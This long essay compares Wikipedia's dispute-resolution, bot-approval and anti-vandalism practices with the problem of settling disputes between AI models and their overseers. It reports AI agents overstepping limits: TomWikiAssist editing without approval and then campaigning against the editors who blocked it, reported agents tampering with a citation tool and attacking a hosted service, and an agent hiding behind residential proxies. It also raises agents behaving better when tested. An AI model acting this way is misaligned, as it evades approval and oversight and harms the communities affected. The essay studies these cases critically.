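# What the editorial governance of open encyclopedias teaches about settling disputed AI claims

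## How an open encyclopedia is run, and what kinds of AI dispute there are

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched it in January 2001, and it is now the largest and most widely read reference work in history, with editions in more than 300 languages. The English edition has over seven million articles. Almost anyone can edit almost any article, usually without giving a real name or proving any qualifications, so editors have had to find ways to settle disagreements with strangers whose expertise they cannot check.

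AI models contradict one another and the people who build and supervise them, often on subjects where nobody involved can simply announce the right answer. Wikipedia's editors have dealt with similar disputes for 25 years and have abandoned some of the procedures they tried. Which procedures could work for AI depends partly on how the encyclopedia is run and partly on what the AI dispute is about.

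### Pages, histories and the people who edit

A wiki is a website whose readers can edit its pages. Each time someone saves a change, the software stores the new version of the page and keeps the old one. It also records the time, the account responsible and a short explanation (the "edit summary") if the editor wrote one. This list of versions is the page's revision history, and any reader can open it. A revert is an edit that restores an earlier version. Reverting takes a click or two, so damage is easy to repair, but two people who disagree can also keep undoing each other's work, which editors call an edit war.

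Every article has a talk page, where editors discuss what the article should contain. They can also tag the article to warn readers that its accuracy or neutrality is disputed. *I Beg to Differ* (2021), a study of disagreement in online conversations, points out that the edit history keeps a record of these tags, so an outsider can later work out who objected to what, and when.

Anyone who changes a page is an editor. About 250,000 accounts edit the English Wikipedia each month. Roughly 820 accounts belong to administrators, experienced editors whom the community has given extra tools. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026), a study of administrators across language editions, lists the main ones: deleting and restoring articles, blocking disruptive users, and restricting who can edit a page. Administrators have no extra say over what an article contains. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American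 nonprofit that hosts the site, says it "does not write or edit" the content.

Three core policies govern the content:

- Verifiability: a reader must be able to check any claim against a published reliable source.
- No original research: an article may not contain claims or conclusions that no published source has stated.
- Neutral point of view: an article describes a dispute fairly without taking part in it.

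Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires whoever adds or restores material to find a source that has already published it, even if that editor is certain of the claim and right about it.

### The path of a dispute

Many disagreements end early, through further edits or a conversation. For the rest, Wikipedia's dispute resolution policy sets out a range of options, which run roughly in this order:

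1. Someone edits the page and explains why in the edit summary.
2. Someone else reverts the edit.
3. The two discuss it on the talk page. Arguing through edit summaries does not count, and almost every later step requires evidence of a real discussion.
4. They ask for an outside opinion, from one uninvolved editor, from volunteers who help the parties look for a compromise, or at a noticeboard for a particular policy, such as the one on neutrality.
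5. They open a request for comment (RfC), a public discussion that invites uninvolved editors to help settle a stated question.
6. They ask the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of editors, for a binding ruling.

Editors can skip steps in dispute resolution. Wikipedia's *Dispute resolution requests/Guide* recommends a third opinion for a simple disagreement between two people, the dispute resolution noticeboard for a complicated one, and a request for comment (RfC) when the talk page has already produced concise proposals. Taking part is always voluntary, but if an editor stays away, the others can reach a consensus without them.

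These steps differ from a hierarchy of courts in one respect, which is that the Arbitration Committee does not hear disputes over the content of articles. An argument about what a page should say in effect stops at step 5, with a discussion among whichever editors turn up, and no higher body can declare one version correct.

### Content and conduct

The path stops there because Wikipedia separates content disputes, which are about what a text should say, from conduct disputes, which are about how a participant has behaved. Under its policy, a dispute is about conduct if the disagreement over the text would disappear once the editor stopped being disruptive, and about content if the two editors would still want different articles.

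Content and conduct disputes have different judges. Content disputes go to the article's talk page, outside editors and requests for comment (RfCs). Conduct disputes go first to the other editor's personal talk page, then to administrators at a noticeboard, and in stubborn cases to the Arbitration Committee. Administrators turn away content disputes brought to their noticeboards. Under the policy, editors should also keep complaints about behavior out of discussions about articles, since such complaints distract from the subject and inflame people. Another, probably stronger, argument for the split is that editors would argue with the risk of a ban in mind if the body that can ban them also decided what was true, though no experiment supports this.

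In practice the two kinds of dispute overlap. In June 2026 editors indefinitely banned Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder. He had tried to start a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity", a group of editors who would work to change how Wikipedia's rules treat different viewpoints, religions, parties and nationalities. Bandler's *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting 'anti-bias initiative'* (2026) reports that Sanger said he was banned for promoting this initiative. Editors said he was banned for "off-wiki canvassing", meaning recruiting sympathizers elsewhere to sway a discussion, which he denies doing. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) sides with the editors, arguing that the draft project broke no rule but the way he gathered support did.

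Under the counterfactual test, this case involves two disputes. Editors would still have disagreed about the proposal if Sanger had recruited nobody, so that dispute is about content. The dispute over his recruiting is about conduct, and by the editors' account, only the recruiting led to the ban. Someone who loses both disputes has little reason to distinguish between them.

Other open reference works have made different choices. The arbitration committee of the Chuvash Wikipedia, a small edition with two administrators, does take content disputes. Editors of the Spanish Wikipedia ran an arbitration committee for two years and then closed it, and *Evaluating arbitration and conflict resolution mechanisms in the Spanish Wikipedia* (2014) examines the committee's cases to find out why. Wikidata, a sister project that stores facts as structured data, can hold two conflicting values for the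 same fact, each with its own source, so its editors do not always have to choose between them. OpenStreetMap, a world map drawn by volunteers, relies heavily on what mappers have seen on the ground, which would count as original research on Wikipedia.

### Four kinds of AI dispute

An overseer is the person or body responsible for checking and correcting an AI system. A judge is the person or model that decides between competing answers. The overseer often acts as the judge, but can also leave the judging to someone else or to a trusted model.

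The simplest kind of dispute arises when two models give conflicting answers about a checkable fact. For example, a parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism might get a yes from one model and a no from another. Published evidence settles the question, so the procedure for resolving the dispute should choose between the two answers.

Two models can also disagree on a question that divides informed people, such as whether mandatory voting is a form of authoritarianism. A judge who picked a winner here would only add another opinion. Both examples come from *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), which uses 198 prompts to study how models respond to a user who demands agreement. The prompts are labeled by whether the user is right, wrong or taking one side of a contested question. The same sorting works when the claim comes from a second model instead of a user, and someone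 has to do that sorting before choosing a procedure.

A model and its overseer may also disagree about a fact, as when a reviewer marks the model's correct answer about COVID-19 as an error because the reviewer firmly believes it is false. Or they may disagree about what a rule permits. Suppose an overseer has told a coding agent not to open customer records, and the agent opens an anonymized copy and says the rule does not cover copies. In Wikipedia's terms, this is closer to a conduct dispute. Both sides agree on what the file contained and what the agent did with it, so more facts about the file may not end the dispute.

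There is some evidence that a model and a person can agree on a question of fact, such as what a source supports, and still disagree about proper behavior, such as how a good answer should have used that source. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), a committee of model judges graded the same answers as human reviewers, and the answers drew on sources that sometimes conflicted. When two human reviewers agreed with each other, the committee matched them 95% of the time on whether the evidence supported a particular claim and 79% of the time on the answer's overall behavior. For items involving misinformation, the second figure fell to 59%, with a kappa of 0.165 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect). These figures probably overstate how well the committee matches human reviewers, because cases on which two reviewers agree tend to be easier.

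An overseer's rules also emerge from disagreement. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, describe how people disagree at every stage of building a system, including when they write the rules for its behavior, and how developers routinely remove these differences by majority vote or averaging. The rule a model receives may show no trace of the dissent. This makes "what the overseer meant" less definite than it sounds, particularly when the overseer is a company rather than a person. Fazelpour and Fleisher also argue that disagreement matters for factual questions as well as subjective ones, because a dissenting view on a complex factual task can contain information that the majority lacks.

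### When the model knows more than the overseer

An overseer who knows as much as a model can handle a factual dispute with it by working out the answer independently and comparing the two. This stops working once the model's knowledge exceeds the overseer's, because the overseer cannot tell whether an unexpected answer is a mistake or reflects something they missed.

Training can make the effects of a reviewer's mistake last. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward answers that rate well. As *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) notes, the method depends on people being able to detect and correct the model's errors. If a reviewer marks down a correct answer, training pushes the model away from it. Strong prior beliefs make this mistake more likely, which is why the study used disputed COVID-19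 claims.

Scalable oversight is the general problem of how people can reliably supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a judge who lacks information and one who lacks the ability to follow the argument, two problems that are easy to confuse. In many earlier experiments the judge lacked information, for example because the researchers had withheld a reference text. Providing the text solves that problem, but it helps much less when the judge cannot follow the argument. Even a knowledgeable judge can be misled by a falsehood too sophisticated for them to reason through.

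An overseer in this position might ask a second model and then have to choose between two answers. Jiang and colleagues write *q* for the probability that a judge choosing between two proposed answers picks the correct one. They assume that *q* never falls as the judge's ability rises, and that it equals ½ when the judge has no ability at the task. They also assume that one of the two answers is right and that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. The value of ½ may be too high, since a persuasive wrong answer could lead a weak judge to choose wrongly more than half the time.

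They then prove that outside advice can be guaranteed to help a judge only if at least one adviser is more capable than the judge, though this condition is not sufficient. This is a problem for the overseer, because the only advisers who can be relied on to add something are also the ones whose work the overseer is least able to check.

Wikipedia's editors deal every day with claims they lack the expertise to judge, and the verifiability policy is largely a way around this problem. An editor who doesn't know chemistry cannot tell whether a claim about a reaction is true, but can usually tell whether the cited textbook contains it. Checking sources should also help someone overseeing an AI wherever a published source exists, but it can't help with a claim that the model is the first to make. This is an argument by analogy, and we would still need to test how often overseers can find and read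 the source.

A model can also make the opposite error, giving in to an overseer who is wrong when its own answer was right. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how 14 models respond when a user objects. It sorts objections by whether they target the truth of the claim ("That's completely false"), the evidence for it, or the model's competence ("Your reasoning is flawed"). It also records whether the model apologized to or praised the user, stayed neutral, or pushed back. Wikipedia's editors would call an objection to the model's competence "commenting on the contributor." Such an objection gives the model nothing to check, so a model that changes its answer in response probably does so for a bad reason.

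### How models differ from editors

Wikipedia's procedures developed around many editors, mostly human, who contribute for their own reasons, such as an interest in medieval Hungary or in punctuation. When a dozen of them agree about a source, they have usually reached that view from different starting points. The 14 models in the study of user objections come from eight developers, and the seven in its most advanced group come from five. Models from different companies need not share the same blind spots. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that systems can each ignore dissent during development and still err in quite different ways, if each drew on a different majority. But we can't assume this will happen when the developers draw on similar people.

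Being able to copy a model makes this worse. On Wikipedia, an outside opinion comes from a different person, who has to spend time on it. Getting one from another copy of the same model takes almost no effort, but the opinion may be worth almost nothing.

The dispute resolution policy states that "there are no deadlines on Wikipedia" and suggests sleeping on an argument. Requests for comment (RfCs) ordinarily run for 30 days. Two AI models can go through the equivalent exchange in minutes, so a procedure that exhausts volunteers might be practical for every disputed answer. But a month also gives other people time to notice the discussion and join in, which faster models do not provide.

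The comparison is most likely to fail over differences in power. On Wikipedia, everyone in a content dispute has the same formal standing, including administrators, and whoever closes a discussion is supposed to come from outside it. In a dispute between an AI model and its overseer, the overseer is often also the judge and can retrain the model until it agrees, which no editor, administrator or arbitrator can do to anyone on Wikipedia.

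## Deciding who may take part: bots, AI agents and their operators

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia without asking first, but permission is required to run a bot, a program that makes changes without a person deciding on each one. Wikipedia's bot policy holds bots to a higher standard than people because they can edit far faster and each edit gets less scrutiny, so a faulty bot can do a lot of damage. The same worry applies to AI agents, language models set up to carry out tasks on their own. Before anyone can settle a dispute involving an agent, they need to know whether it should be taking part and who answers for it.

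### How a bot gets permission

On the English Wikipedia, approval usually goes like this:

1. An editor in good standing, with experience of the kind of work involved, acts as the bot's operator.
2. The operator creates a separate account for the bot. Its name shows that it is automated, and its user page identifies the operator's account.
3. The operator files a public request that states what the bot will do, how often and how fast, with links to discussions showing that other editors want the task done.
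4. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled editors, allows a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
5. The group approves or declines the task. A completely new task usually needs a new request.
6. If the bot runs without approval or strays from its task, any administrator can block it.

One editor, quoted in the policy, compares approval to a driving license. Driving without one can get people into trouble even if they drive well, and having one doesn't entitle them to speed.

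The operator is responsible for everything the bot does and for repairing any damage it causes. Operators also have to answer questions about the bot, and under the policy they should not do so from the bot's own account. The Bot Approvals Group can withdraw a bot's approval but has no authority over the operator, so a complaint about an operator's behavior goes through ordinary dispute resolution.

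The policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling, since a program can't reliably tell a typo from a misspelling inside a quotation. Editors make exceptions if the operator can show that no false alarms will occur, or if the community has agreed to tolerate some, as it has for bots that revert vandalism. Without explicit approval, a bot should make no more than about 20 edits a minute, and for all but the most urgent tasks it should run slowly enough for people to review its work.

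### When bots undo each other

Approved bots can still undo each other's work. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often one bot reverted another in 13 language editions during Wikipedia's first ten years. They included every revert, whatever the reason, and concluded that bots sometimes carried on pointless fights for years.

Geiger and Halfaker reanalyzed cases where one Wikipedia bot reverted another in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017). They sorted the reverts by what the bots were doing at the time and found that most were routine maintenance. For example, when editors rename an article, a bot may update the redirects (pages that forward readers from other titles). If editors later change the name back, a second bot will return the redirects to their old state. This counts as a revert,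 although both bots worked as intended.

Anyone who measures disagreement between AI models by counting contradictory answers could make the same mistake. One model may answer that a law is in force and another that it isn't, because the second has a more recent document. They would probably agree if they had the same document, so a judge would have little to decide.

### TomWikiAssist

In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. The agent that ran it later listed three of them, "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", in a blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. *TomWikiAssist*, an article about the case in the Wikipedia-focused newsletter The Wikipedian, describes "Long Bets" as a competent summary that could pass a casual review. Volunteers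 who check new articles recognized the style as AI-generated and flagged it on March 6.

The agent then disclosed that it was an AI agent built on Claude, Anthropic's language model. It added a notice to its user page, promising to "take responsibility" for checking its own content. The news site ForkLog reports that Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unregistered bot.

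Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk pages. Less than a week later, the blocking editor used the agent's talk page to ask what its purpose had been. The agent replied at length and volunteered the full name of the person it said was its operator. It also posted a complaint about the editors who had dealt with it, citing the civility policy because one of them had called it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and the harassment policy because an editor had tried to halt it. It argued that editors were attacking a private individual by asking who its operator was. The block kept the agent off the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing the complaint there. It then lost access to its talk page too.

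The agent's operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. He had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that the agent chose the articles and saved its edits without his approval. Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction". He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so its public protests may have been partly his idea. According to The Wikipedian, one of the editors found evidence in the agent's public code history that the operator had changed the code during the dispute.

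### What a fair hearing would require

The block itself is easy to defend, and even the agent's blog called it "fair". Jacobs had no approval to run a bot and probably would not have received it. "Articles it finds interesting" isn't a defined task, and writing an article requires judgments about context in nearly every sentence.

The complaint is harder to dismiss because parts of it could have been right. Anyone can check the talk page to see whether an editor used a slur, without first deciding whether an AI agent can be insulted. The agent's account of its own motives is much weaker evidence, because its operator could have prompted it, and a model's explanation of its own behavior may be wrong even if nobody has interfered.

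Wikipedia's existing rules suggest that the operator should bring the complaint. Operators can ask for a review of a refused or withdrawn approval on a noticeboard for bots, where other editors can question them. They don't need to give their legal names, because the bot policy identifies them by their accounts. The agent's own promise to take responsibility gave editors little assurance, because the agent could lose only its account and couldn't repair its articles once blocked.

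For AI systems in general, I think a fair hearing needs at least the agent's instructions, a log of what it did, and a decision by someone who wasn't part of the dispute. The agent should also be able to submit one short statement. Even overseers who care nothing for the agent's interests have a practical reason to allow this, because an agent can break a rule and still be right about a fact. Jacobs's agent maintained that its edits were accurate and cited. A blocked agent could lose the ability to edit but still be allowed to submit a claim with its source. A length limit would matter, since an agent can produce complaints faster than anyone can read them. No one seems to have tested such a procedure.

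It would also be harder to run inside an AI company. The company operates the model, so if one of its reviewers disagrees with the model, a complaint to the operator goes to the other party in the dispute. Someone outside the reviewer's team would have to hear the complaint.

### The ban on text written by language models

On March 20, 2026, two weeks after volunteers flagged TomWikiAssist, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a much stricter guideline on large language models (LLMs). Under the guideline, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited" because such text often violates the core content policies. Invented citations are a familiar example.

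There are two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and accept some of them after human review, provided that the model adds no content of its own (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). They may also use a model to help translate an article from another language edition into English, but Quartz notes that they need to know the source language well.

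Quartz and Information Age both report a vote of 40 to 2, and Adair describes overwhelming support among more than 40 editors. Consensus on Wikipedia formally depends on the arguments rather than the count, but the distinction hardly matters with a margin this wide.

The guideline covers AI-generated text, and the bot policy covers automated editing. Someone who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an article breaks the guideline but isn't running a bot. An agent that sorts articles into categories without approval breaks the bot policy, even if it writes no text. TomWikiAssist would now break both rules.

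### Why narrow rules passed and broad ones failed

Willemien Froneman used page histories, talk pages and requests for comment (RfCs) to reconstruct how editors tried to agree on rules for AI text from 2022 to 2025. Two comprehensive policy proposals failed, although editors widely agreed that AI-generated content was a serious threat. Two much smaller measures then passed. One lets administrators delete unreviewed AI-generated pages without the usual discussion. The other, which Willison (2025) dates to November 24, 2025, is a guideline against using language models to generate new articles "from scratch".

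Froneman calls this pattern the "comprehensiveness trap". A rule that tries to cover everything in advance gives people too many points to disagree on, while a narrow rule against a visible harm lets them put off the rest. Lebleu, who proposed the March 2026 guideline, similarly explains in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) that contributors agreed something had to change but found the earlier proposals too vague or too rigid.

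Suppose a proposal has ten clauses, each acceptable to 90% of editors, and editors oppose the whole proposal if they object to any clause. If objections to different clauses are independent, only about 35% of editors (0.9¹⁰) will support it, compared with 90% for a proposal with just one of those clauses. The real gap should be smaller, because someone who dislikes one restriction on AI tends to dislike the others.

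Timing could also explain part of the pattern, since the narrow rules came later, when editors had seen more AI-generated text. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, quote Lebleu as saying that "the mood was shifting" from cautious optimism to "genuine worry". If timing was the main reason, a broad proposal might also have done better in 2026.

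The March 2026 guideline fits both explanations. It bans more than the November rule did, but it is still short. It is also stricter than Wikipedia's failed large language model policy proposal, which would have allowed AI output if an editor checked it manually and disclosed the model used. So strictness alone doesn't seem to make a proposal fail. I think the safer lesson for people writing rules for AI agents is to begin with one harm and one clear prohibition, and to extend the rule once they have seen how it works.

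### A tool that Korean editors chose to adopt

Korean Wikipedia took a different approach. It has long had too few editors to translate all the articles they want to, and one of them built WikiVault, an editing tool based on a language model, with support from the local association Wikimedia Korea. WikiVault translates articles from English and can also draft short new ones from sources found through Google Search. A person reviews and publishes the result, so WikiVault is not an agent in the way TomWikiAssist was.

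In *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied WikiVault's first months through edit records and interviews with ten of its 55 users. The developers had built in several safeguards. To deter a flood of hasty articles, they require editors to switch the tool on in their preferences. A notice tells users that they must review the translation, and the software tags every edit made with the tool so that others can find it later.

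Those 55 people were about 0.1% of active editors, but with WikiVault they created 11.1% of new articles and added 27.0% of new content, measured in bytes. They did this in only 0.63% of edits. I calculate from these figures that an average WikiVault edit added about 23,000 bytes, compared with about 400 for other edits. The difference is unsurprising because the tool produces whole articles, which someone then has to read.

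Song and colleagues also compared thousands of WikiVault articles with similar articles made without it. The WikiVault articles were substantially longer and attracted meaningful numbers of readers, though neither measure is strong evidence of accuracy. The tool's users took on more reviewing and maintenance, but articles still began to appear faster than the community could check them. Editors organized new reviews and eventually limited the tool's use. The translations also brought over English Wikipedia's choices about what to include and how to present it.

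The study attributes the community's ability to adapt to three conditions: legitimacy (respected members introduced the tool), limitations (its use had bounds) and legibility (everyone could see which edits came from it). The developers released WikiVault before announcing it widely because they expected an argument about AI in general to be exhausting and unproductive. This let editors discuss a tool they could try, but most of them had no say until it was running. Releasing it first was reasonable mainly because people reviewed each article and could remove the tool. I'd be reluctant to copy that approach for an agent that can do damage quickly.

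### Agents that nobody registered

On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation published the results of an investigation into AI agents on its sites. It believes OpenAI operated the agents it describes. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. Wikipedia allows bots if their operators disclose them and the community approves them, but "none of those approvals were sought in these incidents".

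None of the edits appeared on pages general readers would see, and almost all were tests in "sandboxes", or practice areas. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, which the Foundation considers a potentially malicious attempt to use the tool as a relay for fetching data from other services. Agents also tried and failed to compromise a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts. Others made millions of automated requests, which "may have contributed" to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May. The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, or that agents had used its sites to coordinate. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that OpenAI did not respond to questions from the news site The Record.

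The sandbox edits may be less serious than the lack of approvals makes them seem, because the English Wikipedia's bot policy lets operators test a bot in a sandbox without approval, as long as the edits are few and infrequent. That exception would not cover the changes to the citation tool or attacks on a note-taking service. Whoever judges such a case should therefore look at each action separately instead of grouping them all under a single charge of "unapproved bot activity".

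The Foundation was also worried about how much effort it took to find the activity and identify who was behind it. Operators don't always help. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters revealed it.

### What carries over to AI disputes

Four parts of the bot policy look useful for AI agents: registration, narrow permissions, a trial and an accountable operator. Editors designed them mostly for programs that do one repetitive job, so each would need some changes.

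Registration should record which model and version an agent runs on and what instructions it has. The account name isn't enough, because an operator can replace the model or rewrite its instructions and keep the same name. A judge comparing two agents' answers would also want to know whether the same operator runs both.

Permissions should cover particular actions. An agent might be allowed to read a database and propose corrections, while a person decides which ones to save. Specific permissions would also prevent some arguments about what a rule allows. In the earlier example, a coding agent opened an anonymized copy of customer records. A list of the files it could open would have left less room for interpretation than a ban on "customer records".

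A trial is less informative for an agent than for a traditional bot. A bot that fixes redirects will do much the same thing on its thousandth edit as on its first. An agent's behavior depends on what it reads and what people ask of it, so it may meet situations that never came up in the trial. It might also behave better during the trial if it can tell that it is being tested. Even without these problems, a short trial proves little. If an agent makes 100 independent edits with no mistakes, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean about 300 mistakes in 10,000 edits. Random checks after approval would help, as would limiting the agent's editing speed so that reviewers can keep up.

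The accountable operator is probably the most valuable of the four, since a person or company can repair damage, answer questions and be penalized. But all four depend on the operator coming forward, and operators have a reason not to after the TomWikiAssist case. The agent disclosed what it was when volunteers flagged its writing, and an administrator blocked it. According to ForkLog, Lebleu said editors had been lucky that this agent was open about itself, because others have an interest in hiding. Editors also blocked a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was reported on March 19. It had ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies (other people's home internet connections, which disguise where traffic comes from).

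A rough model shows when an operator who cares only about the payoff would register. Let *R* be the value of running a registered agent, *V* the value of running a hidden one that nobody catches, *p* the chance of getting caught and *L* the loss if that happens. Registering pays only if

*R* > (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*.

If registration leads straight to a block, *R* is zero. If an operator who gets caught can open another account, *L* is close to zero as well, and hiding is the better choice unless detection is certain. Better detection raises *p*, but the Foundation's experience suggests that this takes a lot of resources. Greig reports that senators from both parties have suggested making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause, which would raise *L*. WikiVault raised *R* by giving editors a useful tool that they could use openly, with a tag on their edits. The English Wikipedia's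 ban lowers *R* for anyone who wants an agent to write articles, so it may lead some of them to hide, though it also spares reviewers from judging AI-written text case by case.

Registration should work better inside an organization's own systems, where the overseer can refuse access to any agent without credentials. Wikipedia can't do this without giving up the openness that lets a stranger fix an error. Its bot policy has a partial substitute, a rule on "bot-like editing". Anyone whose fast or large-scale edits go against consensus, or contain errors an attentive person would have avoided, has to stop, whether a person or a program made the edits. Editors can therefore act without first proving that an account belongs to an AI.

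The rule does little about an undisclosed agent that edits slowly and carefully. If its edits are accurate and well sourced, the articles may not suffer much. The greater risk is in discussions, where one operator with five such agents could look like five independent editors who agree.

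## Protecting the text while a dispute runs: vandalism, edit wars and page protection

Rules about who may take part stop few vandals, because almost anyone can still edit, and they don't stop two legitimate editors from undoing each other's changes. Readers keep using the article in the meantime, so Wikipedia's editors need ways to remove damage quickly and to decide which version readers see during a dispute. AI agents that share a memory have a similar problem, since one agent may act on an entry before anyone has worked out whether it is right.

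### Why undoing damage is cheap

Because the page history keeps old versions, reverting takes the same effort however much damage there is. If a vandal spends ten minutes rewriting a biography, an editor can restore it with one click. Quick reverts probably also discourage vandals who want an audience.

Most of the work in dealing with vandalism is finding it. In the first half of 2011, the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG broke down four times, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these breakdowns as natural experiments and found that bad edits took almost twice as long to revert, though other editors and tools eventually caught what the bot would have caught.

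Reverting can also be slow when there is a lot of damage. In mid-2018, vandals altered thousands of tasks on Phabricator, the public site where Wikimedia's staff and volunteers track technical work. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Vandalism on Phabricator* (2018) records that the bot repairing the damage kept hitting a speed limit that the site's maintainers had introduced a few hours earlier. One participant estimated that the bot was fixing about 90 tasks an hour and had 35 hours to go. Limits on how fast AI agents can write to a database should exempt the repair tool.

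### Filters and ClueBot NG

Edit filters compare an edit with patterns that volunteers have written, such as the removal of all of a page's text, before the software saves it. English Wikipedia switched them on in March 2009, and *Vandalism*, a draft thesis chapter on the filters, reports that volunteers created about 80 in the first five days. Early targets included obscenities, personal attacks and pages moved to the wrong title. A filter can block an edit, warn the editor or tag the edit for others to check. *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes on the same system, adds that editors can report when a filter blocks their edit by mistake.

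ClueBot NG deals with edits that have already appeared. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, report that it reverted more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, with a median delay of five seconds. It has since become less active. Samwalton9-WMF (2023), in *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?*, found a rate well below the 2,500 to 5,000 edits a day reported in an earlier paper.

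Older bots looked for blacklisted words and caught only 5% to 10% of vandalism. ClueBot NG learns from edits people have labeled as constructive or vandalism, according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*. It estimates how strongly each word and two-word phrase points to vandalism, then feeds those estimates and other statistics about the edit into a neural network. The network scores the edit between 0 and 1, and the bot reverts it if the score is above a threshold.

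The bot's operators choose a false positive rate, which is the percentage of constructive edits they are willing to have the bot revert by mistake. The software then uses labeled edits kept out of training to find the threshold that catches the most vandalism within that limit. The bot catches about 55% of vandalism at a false positive rate of 0.25%, and about 40% at 0.1%.

### What the threshold means in practice

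Suppose people make 100,000 edits and 7% of them are vandalism. That rate is an assumption, but a reader comment on Slashdot's *Competition Produces Vandalism Detection For Wikis* cites a research collection in which 2,391 of 32,452 edits, or 7.4%, were vandalism. ClueBot NG's two settings would then produce these results:

| | 0.1% false positives | 0.25% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vandal edits caught (of 7,000) | 2,800 | 3,850 |
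| Vandal edits missed | 4,200 | 3,150 |
| Good edits wrongly reverted (of 93,000) | 93 | about 233 |
| Share of the bot's reverts that are wrong | 3.2% | 5.7% |

The looser setting catches 1,050 more vandal edits and wrongly reverts about 140 more good ones, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. The stricter setting is better if one wrong revert does more harm than seven or eight vandal edits left for people to find. During the bot's trial, its operators used 0.25%. A participant in *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), Wikipedia's record of the trial, complained that it was discouraging to feel like "prey to a machine" and then face an arduous appeal. The operators later moved to 0.1%. This looks sensible, because a person usually reverts a missed edit later.

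The share of the bot's reverts that are wrong depends heavily on how common vandalism is. If only 1% of the edits were vandalism, the same classifier would be wrong in about 20% of its reverts at the stricter setting and 31% at the looser one. For the same reason, an overseer screening AI agents that rarely misbehave should expect many of the alarms to be false.

A threshold can also fail in a new setting. *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, compares Wikimedia's newer tool, Automoderator, with existing bots. Wikimedia staff used a threshold that they expected to give an error rate of about 1%, based on data from Indonesian Wikipedia. On Simple English Wikipedia, which uses plainer language, Automoderator would have reverted about 580 of 4,508 edits in one week of January 2026, while all the people and bots on that site together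 reverted only 509. The staff concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for that edition.

These errors are hard to measure. An earlier analysis on Wikimedia Phabricator found that about 10% of anti-vandalism bots' reverts had been undone, but vandals may have undone many of these themselves. The 2026 comparison excluded cases where the original editor restored the edit, and found that 6.2% of the reverts by Simple English Wikipedia's existing bot had been undone. That bot had made only about 30 reverts, so the figure probably represents two mistakes.

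### Patrollers, watchlists and hoaxes

People handle most of what the bots miss. Patrollers check recent edits across the site, and scoring models help them choose which to read. For one model, Wikimedia Phabricator's *more better model information and threshold optimizations* gives a threshold that lets patrollers skip about 74% of edits and still see about 91% of the damaging ones. That threshold would be far too loose for a bot that reverts automatically, but a patroller can dismiss a false alarm at a glance. Huggle, a tool described in Wikipedia's *Cleaning up vandalism*, shows patrollers the most suspicious edits first and lets them revert with one click.

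Registered editors can also put articles on a watchlist, which shows them recent changes to those pages. A person who has followed an article for years may notice a subtly wrong date that no scoring model would flag. Watchlists work poorly for articles on obscure subjects, which may have no watchers.

Some hoaxes get past all of these protections. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 articles that English Wikipedia's editors had deleted as hoaxes. Volunteers who patrol new articles flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, but about 1% lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. The true survival rates must be somewhat higher, because the study could count only hoaxes that someone eventually found.

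An article about a fictitious war, the "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years. Successful hoaxes were often well presented. Their median length was 134 words, compared with 71 for legitimate articles, and they contained nearly as many links to other articles as legitimate ones did.

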